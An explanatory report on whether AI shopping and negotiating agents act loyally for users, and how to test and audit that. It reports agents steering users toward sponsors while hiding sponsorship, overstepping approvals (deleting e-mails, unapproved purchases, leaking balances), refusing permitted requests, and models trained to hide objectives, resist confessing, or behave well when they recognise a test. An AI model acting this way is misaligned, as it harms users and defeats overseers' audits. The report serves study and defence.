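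Afterwards the proxy uses its records to write Ruth a report. The report is likely to describe what the proxy did, but Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent's most influential decisions are often invisible, such as which options it considered and which provider it chose by default. The report should therefore also list the best offers the proxy turned down and any publishers it decided not to approach. Ruth has to rely on the proxy for that list unless she can check it against records kept by someone else.

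### Who can change the proxy

Even if Ruth set everything up correctly in March, her proxy may have changed by June. The design determines who could have changed it without her knowledge.

An authorisation file is easy to read, but a deployer that stores it can also edit it. The sample file includes a version history, which helps only if the deployer fills it in honestly. Ruth could keep her own signed copy and compare the two. The deployer could also replace the model that interprets the file without changing the file itself.

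Under HCP, any application with permission to update Ruth's preferences can change them, and so can the company whose model sorts and summarises them. The log would show the change if she looked, but she might not notice that a summary had turned "no rush jobs unless I'm short of money" into "accepts rush jobs".

Zhang and colleagues want the agent to run on the user's own device. It would read her calendar and notifications there, plan the task, and send a cloud service only the goals and limits needed to find candidates. The cloud service would return several candidates with reasons, and the device would check them against her private constraints and choose. *Data Portability Revisited* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for personal data, with applications running in an environment that only the user can access. No remote host could then quietly rewrite Ruth's preferences, but the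 software supplier could still change the proxy through an update. She could refuse updates, but she would then miss security fixes. The cloud service could also leave a good publisher off the list, which would harm her without any change to the proxy. Zhang and colleagues accept that whoever ships the agent can shape its defaults and decide which services it finds.

A hosted assistant runs on a company's servers, and the company can change its model, system prompt, memory or tools overnight. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* responds by treating the agent and the organisation that runs it as one system, with rules that bind the organisation to the consumer's interests. By contrast, Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted a defined duty of loyalty. *What Happens When an AI Agent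 Works for You?* describes Consumer Reports' plan to extend its agent's authority in stages, starting with product research that needs no login, then adding purchases and returns, and later negotiation.

| Design | What the principal controls | Who could change it without her knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation file | Limits, exclusions and stated preferences | Whoever stores the file or runs the model that reads it |
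| Human Context Protocol | Stored preferences and who may read them | Applications with permission to update, and the operator of the memory software |
| Agent on her own device | Data, private constraints and the final choice | The software supplier, through updates |
| Hosted assistant | Her instructions and the settings the host offers | The host |

Ruth could combine these designs by running the proxy on her laptop with an authorisation file and an HCP store. This would give her the most control but also the most maintenance, and self-hosting helped put people off earlier data stores. If she prefers a hosted proxy, she needs a contract that requires notice before any change to the model or its instructions, and a way to detect unannounced changes.

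### When the proxy shapes what its principal wants

So far, Ruth's preferences have been something for the proxy to discover. But a proxy that advises her can also change them.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people ranked stocks and then heard an AI system argue for a recommendation the researchers had assigned it. The stocks were comparably good, and the evidence was the same whether or not the system tailored its argument. Participants reconsidered their rankings more often and moved further towards the recommendation when the system connected its argument to their circumstances, but not when it matched their conversational style. They did not rate the advice tailored to their circumstances as more correct or more trustworthy. Participants who started further from the recommendation moved more, even though they rated it less correct.

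The experiment suggests that Ruth's opinion of the advice is a poor test of whether it has influenced her. A proxy that knows about her rent and her difficult winter has a lot it could use to tailor an argument to her. The experiment doesn't show that the advice harmed anyone, since the stocks were about equally good, and its finding that less expert people may be easier to sway was exploratory.

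The influence can also feed on itself. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, Ruth's liking for steady work over better-paid short jobs starts at 40. The proxy favours steady work at a level of 80, and each conversation moves her a tenth of the remaining distance. After *n* conversations her preference is

80 − 40 × 0.9ⁿ,

which is 44 after one conversation and about 66 after ten. The proxy records her new choices as evidence of what she wants and recommends steady work with more confidence. By then it can report that it is satisfying her preferences very well. In terms of the earlier formula, it has raised its estimate of her benefit, *B*, by changing Ruth instead of finding her better work.

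The numbers are invented, and a good adviser also changes people's minds. If the proxy tells Ruth that a publisher pays late, she should be less keen to work for that publisher. Changing her mind with new information is easier to defend than changing it by presenting the same facts in a more personal way, but the distinction isn't sharp. Her rent is a real reason to prefer steady work, and a loyal proxy should be free to mention it.

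Some precautions would help. The proxy could ask Ruth to rank the offers before it gives its own ranking, so both of them could see whether hers changes afterward. The preference store could give less weight to choices she made after receiving advice than to choices she made alone. She could also write down her longer-term goals and review them once a year without looking at the proxy's suggestions. If she then decides that she wants steady work after all, the proxy has a much better reason to look for it.

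## How far current AI agents act in their users' interests

Ruth's proxy may act against her interests even if it has an accurate record of what she wants. The company that runs it may earn more when she gets a worse deal, which is a problem of loyalty. The way a marketplace or seller presents an offer may sway the proxy, or the proxy may make a mistake or do more than she asked. These other failures are mostly problems of care, unless the company tolerates them for profit. Most of the evidence comes from agents that shop or book travel, so it applies only indirectly to Ruth's proxy.

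### When the company has a sponsor

OpenAI has started to put advertisements in ChatGPT, as Wu, Liu and colleagues note in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026). To find out what models do when their operator has a sponsor, they set up a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt suggested, but didn't require, that it favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission. The model had to recommend either a cheap flight or an equivalent sponsored flight at nearly twice the price. The researchers tested 23 models, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. They picked the sponsors at random each time so that a bias towards a particular airline wouldn't distort the results.

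Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, users whose requests suggested they were well off got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for poorer users.

In a follow-up, the researchers varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000. Most models responded to how much the extra cost would hurt the user, but less consistently to how much the company would earn. This suggests that much of the effect comes from the operator's hint itself, whatever the sum. The models' high starting rates also left little room for a bigger commission to raise them.

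In another test, users asked to book a flight with a specific unsponsored airline, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning brought up a sponsored alternative in more than 90% of trials. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers in any model's answers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, so those users couldn't give informed consent to the commission. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had done comparatively well at recommending the cheap flight, did so in at least 95% of such answers.

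Most models shifted towards whichever side the prompt told them to favour, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to act only for the customer. A deployer therefore can't assume that adding a sentence to the system prompt will make an agent loyal.

This evidence doesn't show that the models are disloyal by nature. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general-purpose assistant comparing brands may have no reason to favour one merchant's revenue, and that merchants who want a salesperson should deploy a separate agent that is open about its commercial role. In the flight experiment, the operator's instructions gave the models a reason to favour the sponsor. Wu and colleagues wrote those instructions, so the results show how little a deployer has to do to turn many models against the user,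 but not how advertising in ChatGPT works. A sponsor's influence would be harder to find if the company had trained it into the model instead of writing it in a prompt.

Users may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI. The open-source models' baseline leaning towards the sponsored flight was close to the original estimate, at 0.81 compared with 0.86. In tests of four prompts that users could add, a request for a table, about thirty tokens long (a sentence or two), defeated the sponsored recommendations. This should work well for someone who reads the answer and then chooses. It helps less when the agent chooses, because Ruth won't see a table of offers unless the proxy stops to show her one.

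A model can also persuade people to choose the sponsor's product themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. Of the people who used a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not significantly higher. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did.

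A "Sponsored" label and an advance warning reduced that figure only to 55.5%, which was not a significant change. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people, but 40.7% still chose a sponsored book. Participants in this group identified the promoted books with an average accuracy of 9.5%. The five models in the experiment, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ significantly.

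It is less clear that the persuasion hurt anyone. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others, and people who had been persuaded were about as likely as the rest to keep their book when offered $1 instead. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points. A fiduciary that took money for such recommendations would breach the sole-interest rule even if they harmed no one. It would struggle to meet even Langbein's best-interest rule if it promoted a book because it was paid to.

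### Amazon's incentive to steer shoppers

Amazon's shopping agents give the company a reason to be disloyal to shoppers, but that doesn't prove that it is. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe "Buy for Me", an agent that Amazon introduced in April 2025. It goes to other companies' websites to buy products that Amazon doesn't stock, while the shopper stays in the Amazon app. It is now part of Alexa for Shopping.

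Amazon benefits when shoppers stay in its app, and it can collect data even on purchases from its competitors, but it may earn less from those purchases. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) describes how access to outside sellers can give consumers better options but diverts sales from the hosted products on which a platform earns commission. If Amazon earned $6 on a $40 kettle and nothing on the same kettle sold elsewhere for $36, a loyal agent would still recommend the cheaper one.

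Genasci Smith and colleagues say that Amazon could steer shoppers towards its advertising partners, but they give no evidence that it does. An agent that buys from other shops gives its users more choice than one that doesn't. Amazon also has a reason to be careful about steering shoppers, since those who keep finding better prices elsewhere may stop using the agent. Finding out whether Amazon steers them would take an outside audit, or disclosure from Amazon about how the agent ranks products.

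### How marketplaces and sellers influence an agent

An agent can favour products that a marketplace displays prominently even if the company behind the agent has no sponsor. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose a product for a typical person from a mock shop with eight products in two rows. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and badges to measure the effect of each.

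All three models favoured the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4, the estimated appeal of a product includes 1.224 points for being in the top row and −1.623 × ln(price). Moving a product up a row therefore cancels out multiplying its price by *k* if

1.623 × ln *k* = 1.224,

which gives *k* ≈ 2.1. So the model was about as likely to choose a product in the top row as the same product in the bottom row at half the price. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a deployer that updates its model may change what its users buy without meaning to.

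Badges also affected which products models chose. A product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time fell to between 7.9% and 8.9% with a "Sponsored" tag, and rose to between 19.9% and 42.6% with an "Overall Pick" tag. The penalty for sponsorship is reassuring, but sponsors usually also pay for a better position, which had a much larger effect than the tag.

Sellers can also adapt their wording to the agents. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. In a quarter of the cases, the product's market share rose by a statistically significant amount, in one case by 23.6 percentage points. A publisher could similarly learn which phrases make proxies accept its contracts, even if the terms stayed the same.

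Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents look for a restaurant or contractor, question the businesses' agents, and pay for an order. A customer gains only if she gets everything she asked for. If her items cost $11 on average, the simulation values a complete order at $22, so she gains $11 by paying the average price. If the restaurant lacks the parking she needs, she loses the $11.

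When the marketplace gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. As the list of results grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed. They also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a fast reply gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than a good offer did. Bansal and colleagues also tested the agents with false credentials, invented reviews and hidden instructions, and report vulnerabilities across models.

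The most demanding test of this kind is the more recent *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), which uses nine marketplaces, including one for freelance services. Each task has one best product for the user. The agent attempts it in a neutral version of the marketplace and in a version that uses eight common sales techniques to promote other products. Both versions have the same products and prices, and none of the techniques involves a false statement. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the version with sales techniques.

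Li and colleagues also tested the techniques separately. The table gives the general shop results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the main test, at its low reasoning setting.

| Techniques in use | How often the agent bought the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Costs that appear only later in the purchase | 83.3% |
| Search ranking that favours certain products | 75.0% |
| Sponsored placement | 63.3% |
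| All eight techniques | 51.7% |

When the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top, the agent looked at it in 60 out of 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from 0. Seeing the product more often explains only part of the increase in purchases.

Agents also added priorities that the user hadn't stated. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a laptop that was light and had a long battery life, changing only the order of the two qualities. Of the laptops it inspected, the model usually bought the one that was best on the quality mentioned first. If Ruth asks for a high rate and a generous deadline, the order in which she lists them could affect which contract she gets.

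Li and colleagues found a partial remedy. Before browsing, the agent writes down the user's requirements and only the priorities she stated, and this record stays fixed. Before buying, it can use a tool to check whether it has searched enough and whether any missing fact could change its choice. In the general shop, this raised the score of GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller model, from 11.7% to 66.7%. Similar advice in the prompt raised it only to 30%, although the agent took nearly as many steps. With the remedy, each purchase takes about 2.6 times as long, a delay Ruth might accept for a year's contract but not for a kettle.

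The remedy helps small models much less. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model of the kind people might run on their own hardware, bought the best product 4.2% of the time with it and 22.9% after additional training. Running a proxy on her own laptop would protect Ruth from a disloyal host, but for now it might leave her with an agent that marketplaces can easily steer.

These figures show that an agent can pursue the right goal and still let the seller decide what the agent considers. A company that owns both the marketplace and the agent could profit from this weakness by leaving it unfixed, without giving the agent any disloyal instruction. The figures don't estimate how often agents fail in real shops, where the eight techniques may not all be present and there may be no single best product.

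### Mistakes and unauthorised actions

Some agents do things that nobody wanted. In February 2026, a security researcher at Meta reported that her agent had deleted e-mails from her inbox, although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount the case and note that the agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software designed without safety guardrails.

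Commercial assistants have had similar problems. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* reports that Annica Benning asked Instinct, a start-up's assistant, for alternatives to a swimsuit she had returned. Instinct sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but Instinct bought a bikini anyway. The approval step covered credit cards, and Instinct had paid with store credit. It also booked a restaurant for an evening despite having information that she had other plans, although the restaurant agreed to waive the $50-a-head no-show fee. Benning says that Instinct works perfectly 90% of the time.

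Another user, Shane Mac, gave a Grok Bot agent read-only access to his bank accounts and used a separate agent for his work messages. The bank agent confused groups with similar names and posted his balances to his company's chat. Its read-only access prevented it from spending his money but not from disclosing his balances to his employees.

Heute's *KI-Agent mit Kreditkarte verprasst Hunderte Euro*, citing The Atlantic, describes a user of the AI agent Instinct who lost $300 when the agent cancelled his flight too early. Another had to pay $200 because it reserved a table in Tokyo when he had only asked for options. A third saved $40 a month on his internet connection with a negotiating script Instinct wrote. Stories like these show what can go wrong but not how often, since people are more likely to report an unexpected purchase than an uneventful errand.

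A deployer's instructions can make an agent more likely to overreach. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested whether sixteen models would buy something when the evidence of what the shopper wanted was missing or conflicting. The prompt said that the user had delegated the purchase, didn't want unnecessary interruptions, and would consider the task unfinished if the agent only made a recommendation. Some models judged well when to buy, but others bought too readily. The overreach disappeared when the prompt asked only for a suggestion. A deployer that earns money from completed purchases has a reason to write the more insistent prompt, and if it does so for that reason, the resulting mistakes are partly a loyalty problem.

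Some complaints about Instinct also concern loyalty. According to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, users reported that the assistant kept and summarised their e-mails after they had revoked its access. That may be a software fault. But the company's terms also give it a broad, perpetual licence to train AI models on users' material, a deliberate choice to use what users confide for its own purposes.

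### Newer models and unaided people

Newer models are better at resisting marketplaces' sales techniques. In the version of Li and colleagues' general shop with all eight techniques, GPT-5 at low reasoning effort never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%, or 90% with high reasoning effort. The improvement vanished in a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort found the best product there in 90% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 runs with the sales techniques, because it stopped on the first page every time. With the remedy, it found the best product 80% of the time.

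The sponsorship experiments used older models, the newest being GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so current models may respond differently to a sponsor. Greater capability may not help, since Wu and colleagues found that larger models treated users better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. The exact preferences for rows and first proposals were also measured in 2025 models and may have changed, although GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to stop on the first page suggests that agents still rely too much on what they see first.

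It is harder to say whether people would do better without an agent. In the most direct comparison, by Salvi and colleagues, users did better with a search engine than with a chatbot only when the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Chatbot users were also more satisfied, though no more confident that the book suited them. In Bansal and colleagues' simulation, which did not test human diners, several commercial models that did their own searching got better results than a rule of choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. This was partly because the rule ignored amenities such as parking, which the agents could ask about.

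Allouah and colleagues also had no human comparison group, and they point out that position and endorsements influence human shoppers too. Li and colleagues did not recruit human shoppers for their marketplaces either. An agent that stops on the first of 88 pages serves its user poorly, but few people would read all 88.

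## Testing and auditing a proxy's loyalty

Researchers set up the agents in these experiments themselves, but Ruth needs to know whether the proxy that negotiates for her is loyal. She can ask for its records, but she signs only a few contracts a year, too few to reveal a pattern. The publisher sees only the messages the proxy sends it. A regulator could demand every customer's records and run thousands of trial negotiations. A method that would satisfy a regulator may therefore be useless to Ruth or the publisher.

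### Scenario tests

One way to test an agent is to invent a situation in which loyal and disloyal agents would answer differently, and then mark the answer. Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* does this with 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. The latest results, from April 2026, came from this procedure:

1. The tester puts the agent's contractual duties and the limits of its authority into the system prompt.
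2. The model receives a request and writes a reply. In one scenario, a user wants a 55-inch television for under $800, and an affiliate deal with Samsung and Best Buy pays a 3% commission.
3. Seven fixed scorers, which are programs that apply set rules, check the reply. They cover the influence of commissions, the chance to confirm a purchase, websites' machine-readable terms, putting the law before company policy, dealings with another fiduciary, disclosure, and multiple-choice answers. A scorer can also return "not applicable".
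4. A model judge assesses the reply as a whole. One model notes what the reply did, such as disclosing a conflict. Another compares the reply with a written description of what a loyal agent should do, and gives it a score from 0 to 1.

The model under test was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business scenarios, according to the judge.

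In all seven failures, the agent refused a request that Greenwood considered within its authority. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model replied that it could only carry out transactions with specific vendors. It refused to recommend a restaurant for a similar reason. The authorisation file limited what the agent could buy but didn't stop it from looking things up. A proxy with this fault would be little use to Ruth, even if it never betrayed her.

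Not every refusal was clearly wrong. One user asked for a credit report on John Doe to give to a bank, and the model declined on privacy grounds. Under Greenwood's answer key, it should have produced the report with care. A human agent might reasonably have asked first whether John Doe had agreed, so handwritten scenarios partly measure whether a model agrees with the person who wrote them.

The results reveal much less about conflicts of interest. Only two consumer scenarios contained one that the scorer could check, and the model passed both. If a model fails a share *f* of such cases, its chance of passing two in a row is

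(1 − *f*)².

A model that gives in to a commission three times out of four still has a 6% chance of passing twice, so two passes can't rule it out at the usual 95% confidence level. The business scenarios added one more pass.

One of the two consumer passes is also questionable. The user wanted a 65-inch television, and the expected answer included disclosing any affiliates. The model listed Samsung, LG and Sony sets without an explicit disclosure, but the conflict scorer passed the answer and the judge gave it a pass of 0.50.

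The model also scored 40 out of 40 for letting consumers confirm a purchase, but this includes replies with no purchase to confirm, such as the refusal to value the Honda. An earlier version of the conflict scorer similarly passed a reply because it detected no compensation, although the scenario included no commission. Greenwood corrected this, and the scorer now returns "not applicable" in such cases.

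The scenarios also omit much of what a proxy does. The model only wrote replies, so it never searched a real shop or negotiated over several days, and nobody tried to trick it. Greenwood hasn't measured how much the judge's scores vary between runs, and acknowledges that a judge that is itself a model may share the faults of the model it is judging. He describes the results as evidence about specific behaviour rather than a certification.

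A deployer could use the scenarios to check whether its agent refuses too much before customers notice. Ruth could run them too, because they are public, but she would be testing a model with her own prompt, so she would learn nothing about instructions that the deployer hides from her.

An earlier paper, *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023), tested whether models recognise what fiduciary duty requires, using thousands of labels built from US court opinions. OpenAI's latest model at the time was 78% accurate, compared with 73% for the release before it and 27% for a GPT-3 model from 2020, which is worse than guessing. Nay expected accuracy to improve as models became more capable in general.

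Recognising a breach of loyalty is useful, but a model that can do so may still commit one. Later tests have also measured conduct. In the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, most models tended to favour the sponsor, even though they were far newer than Nay's and presumably understood fiduciary duty at least as well.

### What an action log leaves out

Records have an advantage over scenarios because they concern real negotiations. In the June draft of the AI AGENT Act from Senator Mark Warner's office, the agent's real-time records cover "actions taken on the user's behalf", and the user can see all of them except any she has told the agent to delete. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would choose or develop standards for making these records auditable, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes a similar task in the version Warner introduced.

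Suppose Ruth asks for the log of the negotiation that got her 10 cents a word. It records that the proxy searched a directory of publishers at 9:02, wrote to three of them at 9:04 and accepted an offer of 10 cents at 9:33. Every entry is true. Ruth can check that the proxy respected her minimum, avoided the companies she had excluded and signed at the time it reported.

But the search had returned 40 publishers. One of them was paying 13 cents, and the proxy never wrote to it because that publisher pays the deployer no commission. Leaving a publisher out isn't an action, so there is no entry for it.

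A better log would also record what the proxy received, including the full search results and every offer, along with its shortlist at each stage. Ruth could then see that the 13-cent publisher was on the list of 40 but not on the list of three. She could ask the proxy why, but its answer would be weak evidence, since a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it made the choice. The directory might also have left a good publisher out of the results it gave the proxy. An auditor could check for this by running the same search from an unrelated account and comparing the two lists.

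The deployer usually writes the log, so it could also alter its entries. One protection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it. Changing an old entry changes every later code. If Ruth or an independent body keeps a copy of the latest code, the deployer can't secretly rewrite what came before. However, a hash chain doesn't reveal whether an entry was false when the deployer wrote it, or whether the deployer left something out.

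A regulator can learn more from logs than Ruth can because it can combine many customers' logs. Greenwood notes that the software behind his tests can take in live data from working agents, so a regulator could score real negotiations in a similar way. Suppose publishers that pay the deployer make 30% of the suitable offers but win 45% of the contracts. That gap would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove disloyalty, because those publishers may also pay faster or offer steadier work. To find out whether the commission caused the gap, someone has to change the commission and keep everything else the same.

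### Paired tests

A paired test runs each request twice, once with a hidden commission and once without. A tester could adapt Greenwood's television scenario by mentioning a 3% commission on Samsung sets in only one run's system prompt and keeping the user's words, the products and the prices identical. A single pair proves little because a model's answers vary from run to run, so the tester uses many different requests and counts how often the choice changes.

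Suppose the tester uses 469 requests. In 47 pairs, the agent chooses the sponsor's product only when there is a commission, and in 23 pairs it chooses it only when there isn't one. In the other 399 pairs, the commission makes no difference to whether it chooses the sponsor. The net shift towards the sponsor is

(47 − 23) / 469 ≈ 5.1 percentage points.

If the commission had no effect, the 70 changes should split roughly evenly. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 47 to 23 less than 1% of the time.

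The number of requests in this example comes from a standard formula. To detect a shift of size *d*, when the choice changes in either direction in a share *s* of the pairs, the tester needs about

*n* = (1.96√*s* + 0.84√(*s* − *d*²))² / *d*²

pairs. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. For a 5-point shift, *d* is 0.05.

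| Share of pairs in which the choice changes | Pairs needed to detect a 5-point shift |
|---|---|
| 5% (every change favours the sponsor) | 155 |
| 15% (as in the example) | 469 |
| 50% (the agent chooses almost at random) | about 1,570 |

The test needs fewer pairs when the request largely determines the choice, because less random variation hides the effect of the commission. Even so, 47 pairs, the number of scenarios Greenwood has, would usually be too few. An agent that behaved as in the example might switch towards the sponsor in five pairs and away from it in two. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time.

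For a deployer that makes 100,000 recommendations a year, a 5-point shift would send 5,000 more customers to the sponsor. If each bought a $750 television at a 3% commission, the deployer would earn an extra $112,500.

The shift proves that the commission influenced the agent, but not that it hurt anyone. If the two televisions are equally good and cost the same, the customers have lost nothing, though the deployer would still have breached the sole-interest rule, if perhaps not Langbein's best-interest rule. So the tester should also record how much worse the sponsored choices were. The requests should come from different kinds of customer, because an agent may treat some customers differently from others, as the flight-booking models did. The tester needs a full-sized sample for each group to draw a separate conclusion about it.

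Ruth can't run hundreds of negotiations, and she can't switch off a commission she doesn't know about. A regulator could require the deployer to supply a test copy of its service in which commissions can be turned on and off. This works when the commission reaches the agent through something removable, such as a line in the system prompt. But if the developer has trained the model to prefer Samsung, the agent will favour Samsung in both runs and the measured shift will be zero.

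Testers can catch some of these trained preferences by swapping the brand names on otherwise identical offers. They would still miss a preference that appears only in circumstances they hadn't thought to test.

### Concealed allegiances

Suppose Ruth's proxy bargains hard with every publisher except one, and gives way to that one only on contracts of more than 200,000 words. If one in 500 negotiations meets both conditions, a random set of 47 tests has about a 9% chance of including at least one of them. The tester would need about 1,500 tests for a 95% chance. Excellent results in all the other negotiations would be no evidence against the allegiance, because a proxy with that allegiance would behave well in them too.

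AI researchers study this problem by training models to hide something and then asking auditors to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026). This result is encouraging, but the experiment tested only one model with one objective.

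Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They took 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each into a model in four ways, which gave them 56 models. Some models learned from sample conversations and others from documents describing the behaviour. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

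The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many different openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text instead of as a chat. The average across tools was only 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best tools that only prompted it.

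One of the 14 behaviours resembles the allegiance in Ruth's case. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation. When it used a tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to ask the right questions, and it succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. An auditor might similarly expose a proxy that secretly favours a publisher by having it write the other side of a negotiation.

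Real audits could be harder than these. The investigator knew that each model was hiding something, whereas a certifier also has to avoid accusing honest deployers. Adjusting models' internal workings to make them more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that behaviours planted by narrow training are easier to find than those that arise more diffusely. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same tools.

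Narrower loyalties are even harder to detect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. The favouritism appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it. But when auditors didn't know which politician the models favoured, five standard questioning techniques never revealed it, even if the auditors knew the circumstances. When they did know the politician, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on any model. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts, and Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that inspect a model's internal workings.

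#### Following the money

Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could test every plausible beneficiary in every plausible situation, but warn that this quickly becomes impractical. With 200 publishers, 50 situations and 20 trials of each combination, an audit of Ruth's proxy would take 200,000 trials.

Commercial disloyalty is easier to investigate than political disloyalty in this respect, because the beneficiary usually pays somebody. If the accounts of the developer and the deployer show payments from only 12 publishers, the audit shrinks to 12,000 trials. The auditor would also need to check ownership, since a deployer that owns a publishing house can profit without any commission. Financial records are therefore a good place to start auditing a model, even though they don't show how the model works.

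Auditors may also find evidence in the training data. Lamerton and Roger had a model rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each of several training sets were. When 12.5% of the data promoted the secret loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from that part. When only about 3% did, one of the three conversations with the highest rating came from it. The numbers are tiny, and a more careful developer could disguise the data, but even one suspicious conversation gives an auditor something specific to investigate. If the deployer licensed the model and never saw its training data, the auditor would need the developer's cooperation.

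#### When an agent recognises a test

An agent may also behave better because it has recognised a test. Sheshadri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hua and colleagues, who studied a model with this "evaluation awareness". Even if the agent doesn't recognise the test, the deployer could produce the same effect by switching off commissions for accounts it knows belong to testers.

If an agent recognises a share *r* of the tests and behaves loyally in those, a true shift of *d* shows up as only

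(1 − *r*) × *d*.

If the proxy recognises 60% of the tests, a 5-point shift shows up as a 2-point shift, and the tester needs five or six times as many pairs to detect it. If the proxy recognises all of them, the tester can't detect the shift with any number of pairs.

Tests should therefore look like ordinary use. With permission, an auditor could reuse requests from real customers, or borrow the accounts of working translators and negotiate through them at unpredictable times. But real publishers would then waste a lot of time negotiating hundreds of contracts that nobody intends to sign. The auditor could instead recruit a few publishers and reimburse them for taking part, as long as neither the proxy nor the deployer can tell which publishers they are.

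### What a certificate would have to cover

A certificate would give a provider the benefit of the doubt under the AI AGENT Act, so the testing behind it matters. The June draft requires certifiers to publish their standards and conduct "periodic assessments", but its certification clause doesn't specify how often, or whether a provider must repeat an assessment after changing its agent.

A certifier should examine the whole service, since the same model can be loyal under one system prompt and disloyal under another. For Ruth's proxy, this would include the model, the system prompt, the memory, the search tools and the deployer's commercial agreements. The certifier would first check the deployer's accounts to find out who pays it and who owns it. It would then use paired tests to measure whether the proxy favors any of those companies, and focus its audit for concealed allegiances on them.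 It would also run its own searches to compare with some of the proxy's logs, and include tasks that a good agent should simply carry out, so that a proxy couldn't earn a certificate by refusing everything.

At least some of the test cases need to be private. Greenwood's are public, which lets other researchers check his work and developers find mistakes. But a developer could train its model on them, and the score would then show only that the model had learned 47 answers. A certifier could publish its standards and a few sample cases, and write new cases for each assessment.

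An agent can change a great deal between assessments. For example, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference for one row of a shop's page. Repeating every test after every minor update would be too expensive, so the amount of testing should depend on what changed.

| Change to the service | What the certifier should repeat |
|---|---|
| A new or retrained model | Everything, including the audit for concealed allegiances |
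| A new system prompt, memory system or search tool | Scenario tests, paired tests and log checks |
| A new company that pays the deployer, or a new owner | Paired tests and the audit for concealed allegiances, for that company |
| A security fix that leaves the model and its instructions alone | A short set of standard tests |
| No announced change | Occasional unannounced tests through ordinary accounts |

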